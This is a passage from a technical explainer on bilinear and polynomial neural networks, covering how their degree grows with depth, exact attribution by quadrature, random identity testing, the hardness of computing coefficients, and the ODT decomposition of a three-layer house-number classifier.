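These counts would matter less if most paths contributed almost nothing, and there is a simple reason why they might. Each use of a bilinear tensor combines two vectors into one. A term of degree k starts with k copies of x and ends with a single vector, so it uses exactly k − 1 tensors, just as a knockout tournament with k players needs k − 1 matches. The quartic term above uses three, because B₁ occurs in it twice and B₂ once. (If there is a constant input, its copies also count as factors, so a term with k ordinary inputs uses at least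 k − 1 tensors.)

Halving every layer's tensor therefore halves the quadratic part, divides the cubic part by 4 and divides the degree-8 part by 128. Halving the input instead has the same effect on the proportions between the parts. These proportions depend on how large each layer's output is compared with the stream it reads, so the same weights can give a nearly linear network on small inputs and a strongly nonlinear one on large inputs.

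Depth works in the other direction, because it adds paths. Suppose there is one input and every layer adds ε times the square of the stream. Among L layers there are L quadratic paths of strength ε and L(L − 1) cubic paths of strength ε². For an input of 1, the ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic term is

(L − 1)ε.

At ε = 0.1, the quadratic and cubic terms are equal at eleven layers. At twelve, the quadratic term is 1.2, the cubic term is 1.32 and the quartic term is about 1.39. The output is about 19.7, and three quarters of it comes from terms of degree five or higher. The network is therefore far from quadratic, even though each layer looks like a small correction to the identity.

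To keep the proportions stable as the network gets deeper, one can make each layer weaker, with ε = c/L. The stack then takes many small steps, and in the limit it follows the differential equation dx/dt = cx² for one unit of time. If cx is less than 1, the output tends to

x/(1 − cx) = x + cx² + c²x³ + c³x⁴ + …

where the series on the right converges only if |cx| is less than 1. Each term is cx times the one before it. With c = ½ and x = 1, each is half the size of the previous one. A thousand such layers have a nominal degree with 302 digits, yet terms of degree ten or lower supply about 99.9% of the output.

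If cx is 1 or more, the output grows without limit as the network gets deeper. If cx is large and negative, the output can stay small even though individual terms are large. With c = −2 and x = 1, for example, the output settles at ⅓, but the terms tend to 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. As the network gets deeper, the terms keep growing over more and more degrees, and the output is small because they cancel. A small output is therefore no evidence that the low-degree terms describe the network.

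The one-input case also gives a bound for vectors. If ‖B(u, v)‖ ≤ ε‖u‖‖v‖ in every layer, then the degree-k part of the network is at most as large as the degree-k term of the one-input stack with that ε, evaluated at ‖x‖. The network reaches this bound only when all the paths point in the same direction. If a layer writes to directions that later layers don't read, the corresponding products vanish, so a stack in which no layer reads another layer's output stays quadratic at any depth.

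### How strongly real networks scale their layers

Dherin and Munn tested how small the layers need to be in practice. They trained residual networks with ReLU layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without the normalisation that usually keeps the stream from growing. With the layers at full strength (λ = 1), a 10-layer network reached 85% accuracy, but a 100-layer network could not be trained at all. Dividing each layer's output by the number of layers n made training possible, with 87.5% accuracy at 100 layers and 81.5% at 1,000. Dividing by √n worked better, with 89.0% and 86.8%. (The 1,000-layer networks were narrower, to save memory.)

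They suggest that dividing by n suppresses the higher orders too strongly, because there are roughly n^k/k! terms of order k, so their contribution shrinks like 1/k!. This is right for linear layers, where (1 + c/L)^L tends to e^c, but it underestimates the higher orders for bilinear layers. In bilinear layers, paths can branch and use the same layer more than once, which offsets the factor of 1/k!, so the series above has no factorials.

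Division by √n is harder to reconcile with the one-input stack, where it would make the ratio of cubic to quadratic terms grow with the square root of the depth, and a deep network would explode. The likely explanation is that real layers do not all push in the same direction. For one input and layers of different strengths, the cubic coefficient is the square of the sum of the strengths minus the sum of their squares. If half the layers have strength c/√L and half have −c/√L, the quadratic term cancels and the cubic coefficient is −c² at any depth. Cancellation can therefore keep a network with larger layers stable, but the quadratic part then no longer dominates. Since Dherin and Munn used ReLU layers, their results do not show which degrees a trained bilinear network would rely on.

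### Redwood's attempt to read a network order by order

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use this kind of expansion to explain language models in 2022. They never published the work, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt later described it and explained why it stalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt studied what determines whether models with two to four layers predict "is" or "was" as the next word. He chose this question because it accounts for a relatively large share of a model's errors, not because he expected it to be easy. He rewrote each model as a sum of first-order terms, which show how individual words affect the prediction, followed by second-order terms, third-order terms and so on. The method worked better on language models built from polynomials, so he switched to those.

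One obstacle was computation. By the fifth order, the expressions had become enormous products of matrices, and the team wrote a lot of code to make computing them practical. In a bilinear stack, one can avoid part of this work by storing the stream as separate vectors, one for each degree. Each layer then multiplies the degree-i vector with the degree-j vector and adds the result to degree i + j. Tracking all degrees up to eight this way takes about eight times the work of an ordinary run, without listing the paths. However, this gives only the total contribution of each degree on one particular input. Greenblatt wanted to know which combinations of words produce that total, and this method does not show that.

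The other obstacle Greenblatt found was that the terms contained a very large number of small heuristics, such as giving a word more weight if it was capitalised. Some second-order terms mainly corrected the first-order sum, and third-order terms adjusted the result again. He saw no simple way to write all this down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He came to think the approach was probably "not native to the way that models work", although he did not consider it clearly worse than the alternatives of the time.

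Greenblatt's account is a recollection of unpublished work on small models, so it cannot settle whether the method would fail elsewhere. But the corrections it describes are what one would expect when terms of different orders partly cancel. A first-order term can then be exact and easy to read but still give the wrong idea of what the network does, because a second-order term cancels part of it.

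## What does a finite degree guarantee about the whole network?

A three-layer network's polynomial has hundreds of trillions of coefficients, too many to read one at a time, but because its degree is at most 8, we can still answer some questions about the whole network. Nine evaluations determine the output along an entire straight line. With four evaluations of the gradient, we can divide a prediction exactly among the inputs, and one random input will almost certainly reveal any difference between two such networks. These numbers do not depend on how many hidden units the layers have. But a finite degree does not keep the output small outside the range that was checked, or make individual coefficients easy to compute.

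### Along a straight line

Let n again be the nominal degree, 2^L. Choose an input p and a direction v, and consider only the inputs p + tv, where t is a single number. Every entry of the input is a linear function of t, so the output is a polynomial in t of degree at most n.

A polynomial in one variable of degree at most n has at most n zeros, unless it is zero everywhere, because one can divide it by (t − r) for each zero r, and each division lowers the degree by one. If two such polynomials agree at n + 1 points, their difference has n + 1 zeros, so they agree everywhere. Evaluating the output at n + 1 points on a line therefore determines it on the whole line, including far from those points.

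For the house-number network of degree 8, the line could be a gradual blend from one photograph into another. Nine forward passes give the exact curves of all ten digit scores along this blend. The difference between two scores also has degree at most 8, so the lead can pass between two digits at most eight times, and the zeros of the difference show where. One can prove in this way that no other digit overtakes the 3 at any point of the blend. (The nine points should lie closer together near the ends, because with even spacing the effect of rounding errors grows exponentially with the degree.)

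A ReLU network is also simple along a line, since it consists of finitely many linear pieces. But for three layers of 256 nodes, Telgarsky's counting argument allows up to 512³ pieces, about 134 million, whereas a bilinear network of the same depth has degree at most 8 at any width. A few evaluations of the ReLU network cannot rule out a narrow spike between the sampled points. Ruling one out requires following the line through the network and finding every point where a hidden unit switches on or off.

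Evaluating the network along a line through the origin also separates its polynomial by degree. Multiplying the input x by c multiplies the degree-k part by c^k, so nine evaluations at different multiples of x determine the value of each part at x. This gives the same totals as tracking each degree separately inside the network, without needing access to the weights. In the two-layer example whose quadratic terms cancel, the coefficient of c² would be zero.

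This exact knowledge covers only the chosen line. Fixing the whole polynomial in 256 inputs would take as many evaluations as there are coefficients.

### Exact attributions

An attribution method assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. Integrated gradients, one of the most common, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The share of input i is

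φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + τ(x − x′)) dτ,

which is the change in that input multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to it along the way. The shares always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. For most networks there is no formula for the integral, so people approximate it by averaging the gradient at many points, and the shares then add up only roughly.

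For a polynomial network, the integrand is a polynomial in τ of degree at most n − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at m special points, and it is exact for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1, so n/2 points are enough to compute the integral exactly.

The special points are the zeros of the Legendre polynomial P of degree m, whose product with any polynomial of degree below m integrates to zero. Dividing the integrand g by P gives g = qP + r, where q and r have degree below m. The qP term therefore integrates to zero, and it adds nothing to the weighted sum because P is zero at every point used. Only r remains, and its values at the m points determine it and therefore its integral.

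A single bilinear layer has n = 2 and needs only one point, the midpoint. The earlier example layer computes 3x₁² + 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂², which is 35 at the input (1, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), the midpoint is (½, 1), where the slopes are 13 and 11. Multiplying them by the changes of 1 and 2 gives shares of 13 and 22, which add up to 35. Dividing up the three terms gives the same shares. The terms equal 3, 20 and 12 at (1, 2), and each variable gets its own square term plus half of the product term. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients always divides a term among the variables in proportion to how often each one occurs in it.

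Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a network around this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. Their model takes a graph, such as a molecule, and repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. It uses z + θz², with a learned θ, in place of ReLU. This equals z(1 + θz), so each block is a special case of a bilinear layer with a constant input. Four blocks give degree 16, so eight points should be enough. The gap between the sum of the shares and the change in output fell to the level of 32-bit rounding error with eight points, while the usual approximations reduced it only gradually as they used more points.

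The polynomial version was less than one percentage point behind the standard network on four benchmarks and slightly ahead on the fifth, though it trained for more epochs on three of the five. Feng and colleagues had to replace ordinary normalisation with a fixed learned scaling and attribute the raw class scores instead of the softmax probabilities.

Piecewise-linear networks, like polynomials, allow exact attributions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) obtains them by splitting the path into pieces on which the network is linear, so the gradient is constant on each. The number of gradients needed depends on how many pieces the path crosses and is sometimes high. A bilinear network has the advantage that this number is known in advance, whatever the input. It is 4 for three layers and 512 for ten.

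Even exact shares show little about how the inputs interact. At the point (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ each receive a share of 5 for both 10x₁x₂ and 5x₁² + 5x₂², although only the first function contains an interaction. The shares also depend on the rule chosen for dividing each term. Integrated gradients assigns x₁ two thirds of x₁²x₂, whereas the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides it equally. The quadrature computes the shares exactly, but they only summarize one prediction and do not exactly describe the network.

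### A polynomial transformer with exact word scores

In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) used the same quadrature on a small transformer. They wanted a model that could run on optical or quantum hardware, where detectors naturally measure products of two signals, so they built every nonlinear step from such products. The model takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Its MLP layers are bilinear, and each attention weight is the squared overlap between two vectors, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps for all the words.

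That division is a form of normalisation, and it makes the model non-polynomial. Tongloy and colleagues left out layer normalisation, but they kept divisions in attention, in a running sentence average, and in the final step that turns the outputs into probabilities. When they explain a prediction, they hold these divisors at their values for that input. The result is a polynomial in the strengths with which the words enter the model. It matches the model at the input but not along the path from the baseline. Each sentence pair has its own polynomial, and the exactness applies to that substitute rather than to the model.

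An overlap between two vectors has degree 2, and squaring it gives degree 4. Multiplying by the information that attention moves gives 5, and the bilinear layer doubles this to 10. A second block raises the degree to 100, and squaring at the output makes it 200, so 100 points are enough to compute the word scores. On 1,000 test pairs, the scores added up to the explained probability to within about 10⁻¹³. This probability is measured from the fixed share of about one third that each class gets without any information. In a check on ten pairs, 30 points gave practically the same scores.

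To test whether the scores identify the words that matter, the team deleted the top-ranked word and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in 44% of pairs, compared with 31% for integrated gradients on an ordinary softmax transformer of the same size and similar accuracy. But a method that needs much less computation, which multiplies each word's strength by the gradient at the input alone, reached 43% on the polynomial model. Deleting every word in turn and picking the most influential one reached 53%. The team concluded that exactness guarantees the sum of the scores but not the best ranking.

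Holding the divisors fixed had a clearer benefit at the bottom of the ranking. Deleting the five lowest-ranked words then changed the answer in only about 1% of pairs, against about 6% for the low-compute gradient method with nothing held fixed. Recomputing the divisors along the path also changed the scores substantially, producing a ranking that correlated only 0.21 to 0.36 with the original.

The same paper contains an ablation, an experiment that swaps one component at a time, on a version of the model without the hardware constraints. Replacing its bilinear layers with GELU layers, which use a smooth relative of ReLU, gave these results:

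| MLP layer | Accuracy | Typical gap in the sum | Answer changes without the top word | Answer changes without the bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 79.0% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 45% | 2% |
| GELU | 77.1% | 0.004 | 27% | 11% |

Tongloy and colleagues conclude that the quality of the scores depends on the whole model being one polynomial. But numerical error can hardly be the main cause of the large drop, since a typical gap of 0.4% is too small to reorder the words so often. Swapping the layer also changes what the model learns, and the experiment covers one dataset and three training runs per model. They also tried softmax attention in this model, but without layer normalisation the model trained poorly and reached only about 65% accuracy, so those runs are not a fair comparison.

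Depth is a bigger obstacle here than in a purely bilinear stack. Each block multiplies the degree by ten, so four blocks need 10,000 points and twelve would need a trillion. Twelve bilinear layers need 2,048.

### Testing whether two networks are identical

Suppose someone has rewritten a network, perhaps by merging some of its matrices, and claims that it still computes the same function. Comparing coefficients is hopeless, but comparing outputs at random inputs works remarkably well. Let S be a finite set of numbers, such as the whole numbers from 1 to a million, and draw every input independently from S. If the two networks compute different polynomials of degree at most n, the probability that they agree at the random point is at most

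n/|S|,

where |S| is the number of values in S. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. For two three-layer networks and a million values, the probability of missing a difference is at most 8 in a million. For ten layers it is about 0.1%, and a second random input reduces it to about one in a million. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound.

The proof starts from the difference of the two polynomials, which is not zero everywhere. With one input, the difference has at most n zeros, so at most n of the |S| values make it zero. With more inputs, if the highest power of x₁ in the difference is k, the coefficient of that power is a polynomial in the other inputs, of degree at most n − k. By the same argument with one input fewer, a random choice of the other inputs makes this coefficient zero with probability at most (n − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, the difference becomes a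 polynomial of degree k in x₁, and a random x₁ makes it zero with probability at most k/|S|. The difference is therefore zero with probability at most the sum of these bounds, n/|S|.

This test checks a global property without any data, and it still works when layers are composed. It needs exact arithmetic, which is possible because computers store weights as fractions. The whole calculation can be done modulo a large random prime to keep the numbers short. But the test gives only a yes or no result, so two networks that differ by a billionth in one coefficient count as different, as do practically any two networks from separate training runs.

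Two polynomials that agree on a region, however small, agree everywhere. ReLU networks lack this property. For example, one can compute the function that is zero below 5 and x − 5 above it, which matches the zero function on every input below 5. A bilinear network can't be exactly zero on one region and nonzero elsewhere, but it can come close. Ten layers that each square their input compute x¹⁰²⁴. At x = 0.9 this is about 10⁻⁴⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while at x = 1.1 it is more than 10⁴².

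### Outside the range that someone has checked

How far can a polynomial rise if its output stays between −1 and 1 for all inputs in that same range? The Chebyshev stack, in which every layer computes 2x² − 1, gives the largest possible values:

| Layers | Degree | Largest value at x = 1.1 | Largest value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.42 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.03 | 97 |
| 3 | 8 | 17.4 | 18,817 |
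| 4 | 16 | 604 | 708,158,977 |

Each further layer roughly squares the value and doubles the result. With ten layers, the output at x = 1.1 can have 197 digits, even though the input is only 10% outside the range.

Counting zeros shows why nothing grows faster. If some polynomial p of degree at most n stayed within the same limits but exceeded the Chebyshev polynomial at x = 2, we could scale p down until the two were equal there. The scaled p would stay strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval, where the Chebyshev polynomial alternates between 1 and −1 at n + 1 points. The two would therefore cross n times inside the interval and meet once more at x = 2. Their difference would have n + 1 zeros but degree at most n, which is impossible for two different polynomials. The same argument works at any other point outside the interval.

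A finite degree gives a global bound, but one far too loose to be useful for a deep network. If a network's output stays between −M and M for all inputs of length at most 1, then for a longer input the output is at most M times the Chebyshev polynomial of the network's degree, evaluated at the input's length. The bound follows from restricting the network to the line through the origin and the input. Using it also requires first establishing M. For a quadratic without linear terms, M can be computed from the eigenvalues, but no efficient general method is known for higher degrees.

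A bilinear network also has no global Lipschitz constant, which is a number K such that the output changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. The slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, and every polynomial of degree two or more does the same along some line, so even a single bilinear layer has no such K. A ReLU network does have one, and the product of its weight matrices' largest stretching factors is a valid but usually very loose value.

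The degree limits the slope on a bounded range. Markov's inequality for polynomials states that if a polynomial of degree n stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, its slope on that interval is at most n². Three layers give a degree of up to 8 and so a slope of up to 64, while ten layers give a degree of up to 1,024 and a slope limit of more than a million. Any claim about the size or stability of a bilinear network's output must therefore be restricted to a range of inputs, and even within that range it weakens quickly with depth.

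Trained networks may behave much better than these extremes. When Tongloy and colleagues multiplied all the word strengths in their model by 1.5, the answer changed in only 5.5% to 9.5% of 200 test pairs, depending on the training run. However, that model's attention and output steps divide by sums that grow with the input, and a purely bilinear stack has no such division. Feng and colleagues warn that repeated squaring can make the values inside their network grow, so they used a moderate number of blocks.

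### When a single coefficient is out of reach

Any coefficient of a single bilinear layer is a short sum over the hidden units, but computing even one coefficient of a deep stack can be infeasible.

Take n inputs, where n is a power of two, and n weighted sums of these inputs, with the weights in the rows of a matrix A. The first bilinear layer multiplies the sums in pairs. The next layer multiplies the results in pairs, and after log₂ n layers a single number is left, the product of all n sums. The network needs only n − 1 hidden units. For n = 2 it computes

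(ax₁ + bx₂)(cx₁ + dx₂),

and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is ad + bc. In general, to form the term x₁x₂…xₙ, one takes a different input from each of the n sums, multiplies the corresponding weights, and adds up the results for every possible assignment. This total is the permanent of A. It has the same terms as the determinant, but all with a plus sign.

The signs in the determinant let us compute it in about n³ steps, because adding multiples of one row to another simplifies the matrix without changing the determinant. The same operation can change the permanent, which has no signs, so this shortcut doesn't work for it. If A contains only zeros and ones, its permanent counts the ways to give n people one job each from n jobs when each person can do only some of them. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard even in this case. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains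 the problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when each solution is easy to verify, such as the completed grids of a generalised sudoku. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in this class. Most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a fast method.

*Approximating Multilinear Monomial Coefficients and Maximum Multilinear Monomials in Multivariate Polynomials* (2010) proves the same hardness for coefficients in another family of short product formulas, also by encoding the number of complete matchings. Even counting the terms can be hard. *Monomials in arithmetic circuits* (2011) studies programs that only add and multiply, which a bilinear stack with a constant input can imitate layer by layer. The proof replaces each 1 in a matrix of zeros and ones with its own variable. The determinant of the new matrix is easy to compute,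 but its expansion has exactly one term for each way to pick a 1 from every row without using a column twice, so counting the terms amounts to computing the permanent of the original matrix.

These results concern networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. In a shallow network, one can find a coefficient by running the model. For two inputs, the coefficient of x₁x₂ in a quadratic is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

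which gives 16 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 10 for the layer used above. The coefficient of a product of n different inputs takes 2ⁿ runs, one for every way to set those inputs to 0 or 1 (with all other inputs at 0). That is 256 runs for three layers and 65,536 for four, but 4.3 billion for five and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. The best known exact methods for the permanent also take a number of steps that grows roughly like 2ⁿ. So for the three-layer house-number network, any one coefficient is easy to obtain, and the difficulty is that there are so many of them. In the six-layer product network, which has 64 inputs and 63 hidden units, a forward pass takes a few thousand multiplications, yet one coefficient is already out of reach.

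The weights still describe the network exactly, but one can no longer use them to look up any interaction of interest.

### Are bilinear networks easier to prove things about?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate a network's average behavior without relying on random samples. In *ARC progress update*, Eric explains why this could matter for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to see the output once. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability from roughly a million samples and multiply the results.

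A comment on the post suggested that bilinear layers would be easier to prove things about than standard MLP layers, because a bilinear layer has no on-off switching that depends on the input and the tensors of several layers combine into one. The commenter offered this as an intuition and did not claim to understand ARC's work in detail.

ARC's methods lend this some support. One of them, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. They include means, variances and their counterparts for larger groups of variables. The method has rules for sums and products but none for ReLU, so ARC first has to replace each ReLU with an approximating polynomial. Bilinear layers would remove this step and the error it introduces.

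Two larger difficulties remain. First, the number of cumulants grows so fast that one has to drop most of them. Eric notes that for a two-layer network with badly chosen weights, the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones, so dropping the high orders can give a poor estimate. A finite degree does not prevent this. Second, the probability of a catastrophe is the probability that some output crosses a threshold. Even an exact formula for the average output would not give this probability, because whether an output crosses a threshold is not a polynomial function of the input.

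ARC's explanations do not need to be readable by people, and Eric expects them to be as large as the network and possibly incomprehensible. The number of inputs in each interaction therefore matters less to this project than whether an algorithm can use the polynomial efficiently. If the usual belief about #P is right, Valiant's theorem rules that out for the worst weights, but trained or random weights could be easier. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* includes permanents of random matrices among its test problems. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. On several other problems, it roughly matches random sampling or does better. It still lags behind sampling on permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones, so the permanent remains difficult even with random weights.

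## What does a decomposition of the whole stack recover?

In the three-layer house-number classifier, most of the weight in the whole tensor lies in a few directions at each connection between layers. Dooms and colleagues found this with ODT (Orthogonalisation, Diagonalisation and Truncation), an algorithm that analyses all the layers together. They also found that the first two layers are almost linear, which let them trace what the network responds to in each digit back to the pixels and display it as a picture, using only the weights. ODT's error bound can be computed without data, but it applies to the tensor, and for a deep network it constrains the outputs very little.

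### The problem with ranking directions layer by layer

The classifier is a χ-net, short for Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network. A linear embedding turns the pixels into 256 numbers, three bilinear layers process them, and a linear unembedding turns the result into ten digit scores. Four bonds connect these five parts. The aim is to find which directions matter at each bond, so that one can study those and delete the rest.

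For a single matrix, the standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and gives each one a size, its singular value. One could apply it to each layer separately, after flattening the layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. But this can give the wrong ranking. Take a two-layer stack whose first layer computes

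a = 10x₁² and b = x₂²,

and whose second layer computes 0.001a² + b². In the first layer, a is ten times as large as b. In the second, b² has a thousand times the weight of a². The whole stack computes

0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴,

so b is in fact ten times as important as a. Someone who used the first layer's SVD to delete one direction would delete b, and lose the larger term.

The factor of 10 in the first layer is also arbitrary. We could divide a by 10 there and multiply its coefficient in the second layer by 100, and the function would stay the same. More generally, we can insert any invertible matrix at a bond, followed by its inverse. This changes the tensors on both sides but not the whole tensor, a freedom that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call gauge symmetry. A ranking based on one layer's weights therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of that layer's output. ODT avoids this by measuring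 every direction's weight in the whole tensor.

### How ODT works

ODT starts with each layer's symmetrised tensor, flattened into a matrix as above. An RQ decomposition writes this matrix as a product RQ, where R is a small square matrix and the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Q replaces the original layer, and R is multiplied into both input slots of the next layer. Repeating this from the embedding up to the last bilinear layer gives every part except the unembedding perpendicular rows of length 1, and the network still computes the same function.

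In the example, R multiplies a by 10 and b by 1. After R moves into the second layer, the first layer computes just x₁² and x₂², and the second layer's coefficient 0.001 becomes 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1. The two directions now have comparable units.

ODT next finds the weight of each direction at a bond by diagonalising a Gram matrix. To form this matrix, it multiplies the whole tensor by itself and sums over every index except the one at that bond, which leaves one row and one column for each dimension of the bond. The eigenvectors are the directions that ODT ranks, and each eigenvalue is the squared Frobenius norm of the part of the tensor that passes through that direction. The procedure is the same as cutting the tree at one bond, flattening the whole tensor into a matrix along the cut, and taking its SVD.

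Doing this directly would mean summing over about 10¹⁹ entries per digit for the house-number network. The first step makes this unnecessary. Because the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, Q times its transpose is the identity, so every branch below or beside the bond cancels against its own copy. Only the layers between the bond and the output remain. At the top bond, the Gram matrix is the unembedding's transpose times the unembedding. If G is the Gram matrix above a layer and C is the layer's tensor, the Gram matrix below it is

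G′ⱼₘ = Σ Cₚⱼₖ Gₚₛ Cₛₘₖ,

with the sum over p, s and k. The index k belongs to the layer's other input slot, whose branch has cancelled. ODT applies this formula once per layer, from top to bottom.

In the example, the Gram matrix between the two layers has rows (0.01, 0) and (0, 1). The square roots of its eigenvalues are 0.1 and 1, so b ranks first, by the correct factor of ten.

The unfolded tree of a three-layer network contains eight copies of the bond after the embedding. According to an informal tutorial from CompInterp, the project behind χ-nets, these copies are interchangeable because every layer is symmetric in its two inputs, so one eigendecomposition per bond is enough.

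ODT truncates the network by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each bond and multiplying them into the parts on either side, which makes those parts smaller. In the example, deleting a leaves x₂⁴ and changes the tensor by 10% of its norm, while deleting b would change it by more than 99%.

For L layers of width h, the whole procedure takes time on the order of L·h⁴ and memory on the order of h³. The time comes from decomposing and multiplying matrices with h rows and h² columns, and the memory from writing out each layer's tensor in full. Time grows only linearly with depth, but doubling the width multiplies the time by 16 and the memory by 8. At width 256, one layer's tensor has about 17 million entries. At width 4,096 it would have 69 billion, which would take 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. Dooms and colleagues say that running time is rarely the problem, and that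 memory is the main obstacle for wide models.

### What the house-number classifier contained

The network, trained for 20 epochs on greyscale images with random noise added, classified about 85% of the test images correctly. ODT could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions without lowering this accuracy, and about 90% with only a small drop.

The comparison of ODT with a separate SVD of each layer uses the effective dimension of each bond, roughly the number of directions that hold most of the weight.

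| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| First to second layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Second to third layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Third layer to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network as a whole looks simple, although none of its layers does by itself. Part of this contrast comes from the network having only ten outputs. At most ten directions at the last bond can affect them, so ODT could not have given a value above ten there, whereas a layer's own SVD does not depend on anything above that layer.

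The very low values at the first two bonds come mostly from one direction, the constant input. When the team left it out, the effective dimension was about 14 for every layer, which is much higher than 2.1 but still far below 256. They believe this number reflects the dataset, in which images of house numbers vary in about 14 important ways.

Accuracy also depends on more directions than these figures suggest. It has already begun to fall when 90% of the dimensions are removed, leaving an average of about 26 per bond, so some directions with little weight in the tensor must matter for some images. The loss, which also measures how confident the network is in its answers, dips after about 90% of the dimensions are removed and then rises sharply. Dooms and colleagues are uncertain why, but one hypothesis they suggest is that the network has a general core plus many accidental correlations.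 Removing only some of the correlations might unbalance it, while removing all of them would help.

### From near-linear layers to pictures of digits

In the decomposed network, the constant input has its own direction at each bond, although ODT does not require this. Interactions with this direction make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these two layers mostly compute weighted sums of their inputs, and only the third layer does much multiplication between non-constant inputs.

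Pearce and colleagues could display the eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer as images because that layer's input was a linear function of the pixels. In a three-layer network, the third layer's input is a polynomial of degree four. But if the first two layers are nearly linear, one can ignore their products and keep only the linear part of each output p,

2 Σₖ Cₚ₀ₖ xₖ,

where index 0 stands for the constant. (The 2 appears because the constant can fill either input slot.) The team combined the third layer with the unembedding, which gives one interaction matrix per digit, and computed its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs. Replacing those outputs with their linear parts turns it into a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, and repeating this for the first layer and the embedding turns it into a weighted sum of pixels, which is an image.

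The resulting images are easy to recognise. For the digits the team examined in detail, the first positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most distinctive stroke. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. Those for 5, for example, show a stroke that closes the top, which would make it look like a 9.

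These features can also explain individual predictions. In one case, the network correctly classified a 3 that looked a lot like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect was for the digit 9, but a long tail of negative features reduced the score for 9 just enough for 3 to score higher. An explanation that listed only the strongest feature would have supported the wrong digit.

This way of drawing pictures works only if the lower layers are close to linear. If the second layer mainly multiplied its inputs, one eigenvector of the third layer would correspond to a quadratic polynomial in the second layer's inputs, with up to 257 eigenvectors of its own. Each of these would need up to 257 more in the first layer, for a total of up to about 66,000. Pearce and colleagues had warned about this exponential growth. The result would also be a nested set of products of patterns, which no single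 image can show.

A layer whose linear part makes up 90% of its norm is not guaranteed to be nearly linear on real inputs. For example, the quadratic 3x + x² has a symmetric matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), and the linear part makes up about 90% of its norm. The linear term is three times the size of the quadratic term at x = 1, but the two are equal at x = 3, and the quadratic term is more than three times as large at x = 10. The Frobenius norm weights the constant like any other input, so it underestimates the products when the other inputs are large. The recognisable digits suggest that the linear approximation captures something real on this dataset. Deleting the products from the first two layers and measuring how much accuracy falls would test this more directly.

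The team's comparison of networks of different depths gives some indirect evidence. They trained χ-nets with one to four layers and, as a baseline, ReLU networks of the same depths.

| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%, so the task needs products. But a single bilinear layer came within 1.6 percentage points of the three-layer network. *Deep Interpretable Models*, a web summary of the project by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, describes the dataset as one that single-layer models can't solve. The table doesn't really support this, unless "solve" refers to the last few percentage points.

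Two linear layers followed by a quadratic one compute a quadratic function, which a single wide enough bilinear layer could also compute. The network that ODT simplified so well may therefore gain little from its depth. Whether deeper or more capable networks are also nearly linear in their early layers would have to be tested separately.

The table also shows that the χ-nets are between 1.5 and 2.2 points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth. Dooms and colleagues describe this as near-parity. They add that ReLU networks benefit from more passes over the same data while χ-nets sometimes do not, so longer training may not close the gap when data is scarce.

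### What the truncation bound guarantees

ODT can calculate in advance how much of the tensor a truncation could remove. At one copy of a bond, the squared norm of the lost part is the sum of the deleted eigenvalues. The unfolded tree of a three-layer network has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 copies of its four bonds, and a network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1. In the worst case the squared errors of all the copies add up. To keep the total change below a fraction ε of the tensor's norm, it is enough that the deleted eigenvalues at each bond make up no more than

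ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1)

of the sum of all eigenvalues at that bond. For ε = 10%, this allows each bond of a three-layer network to lose about 0.067% of the squared norm. With ten layers, the allowance shrinks to about 0.0005%.

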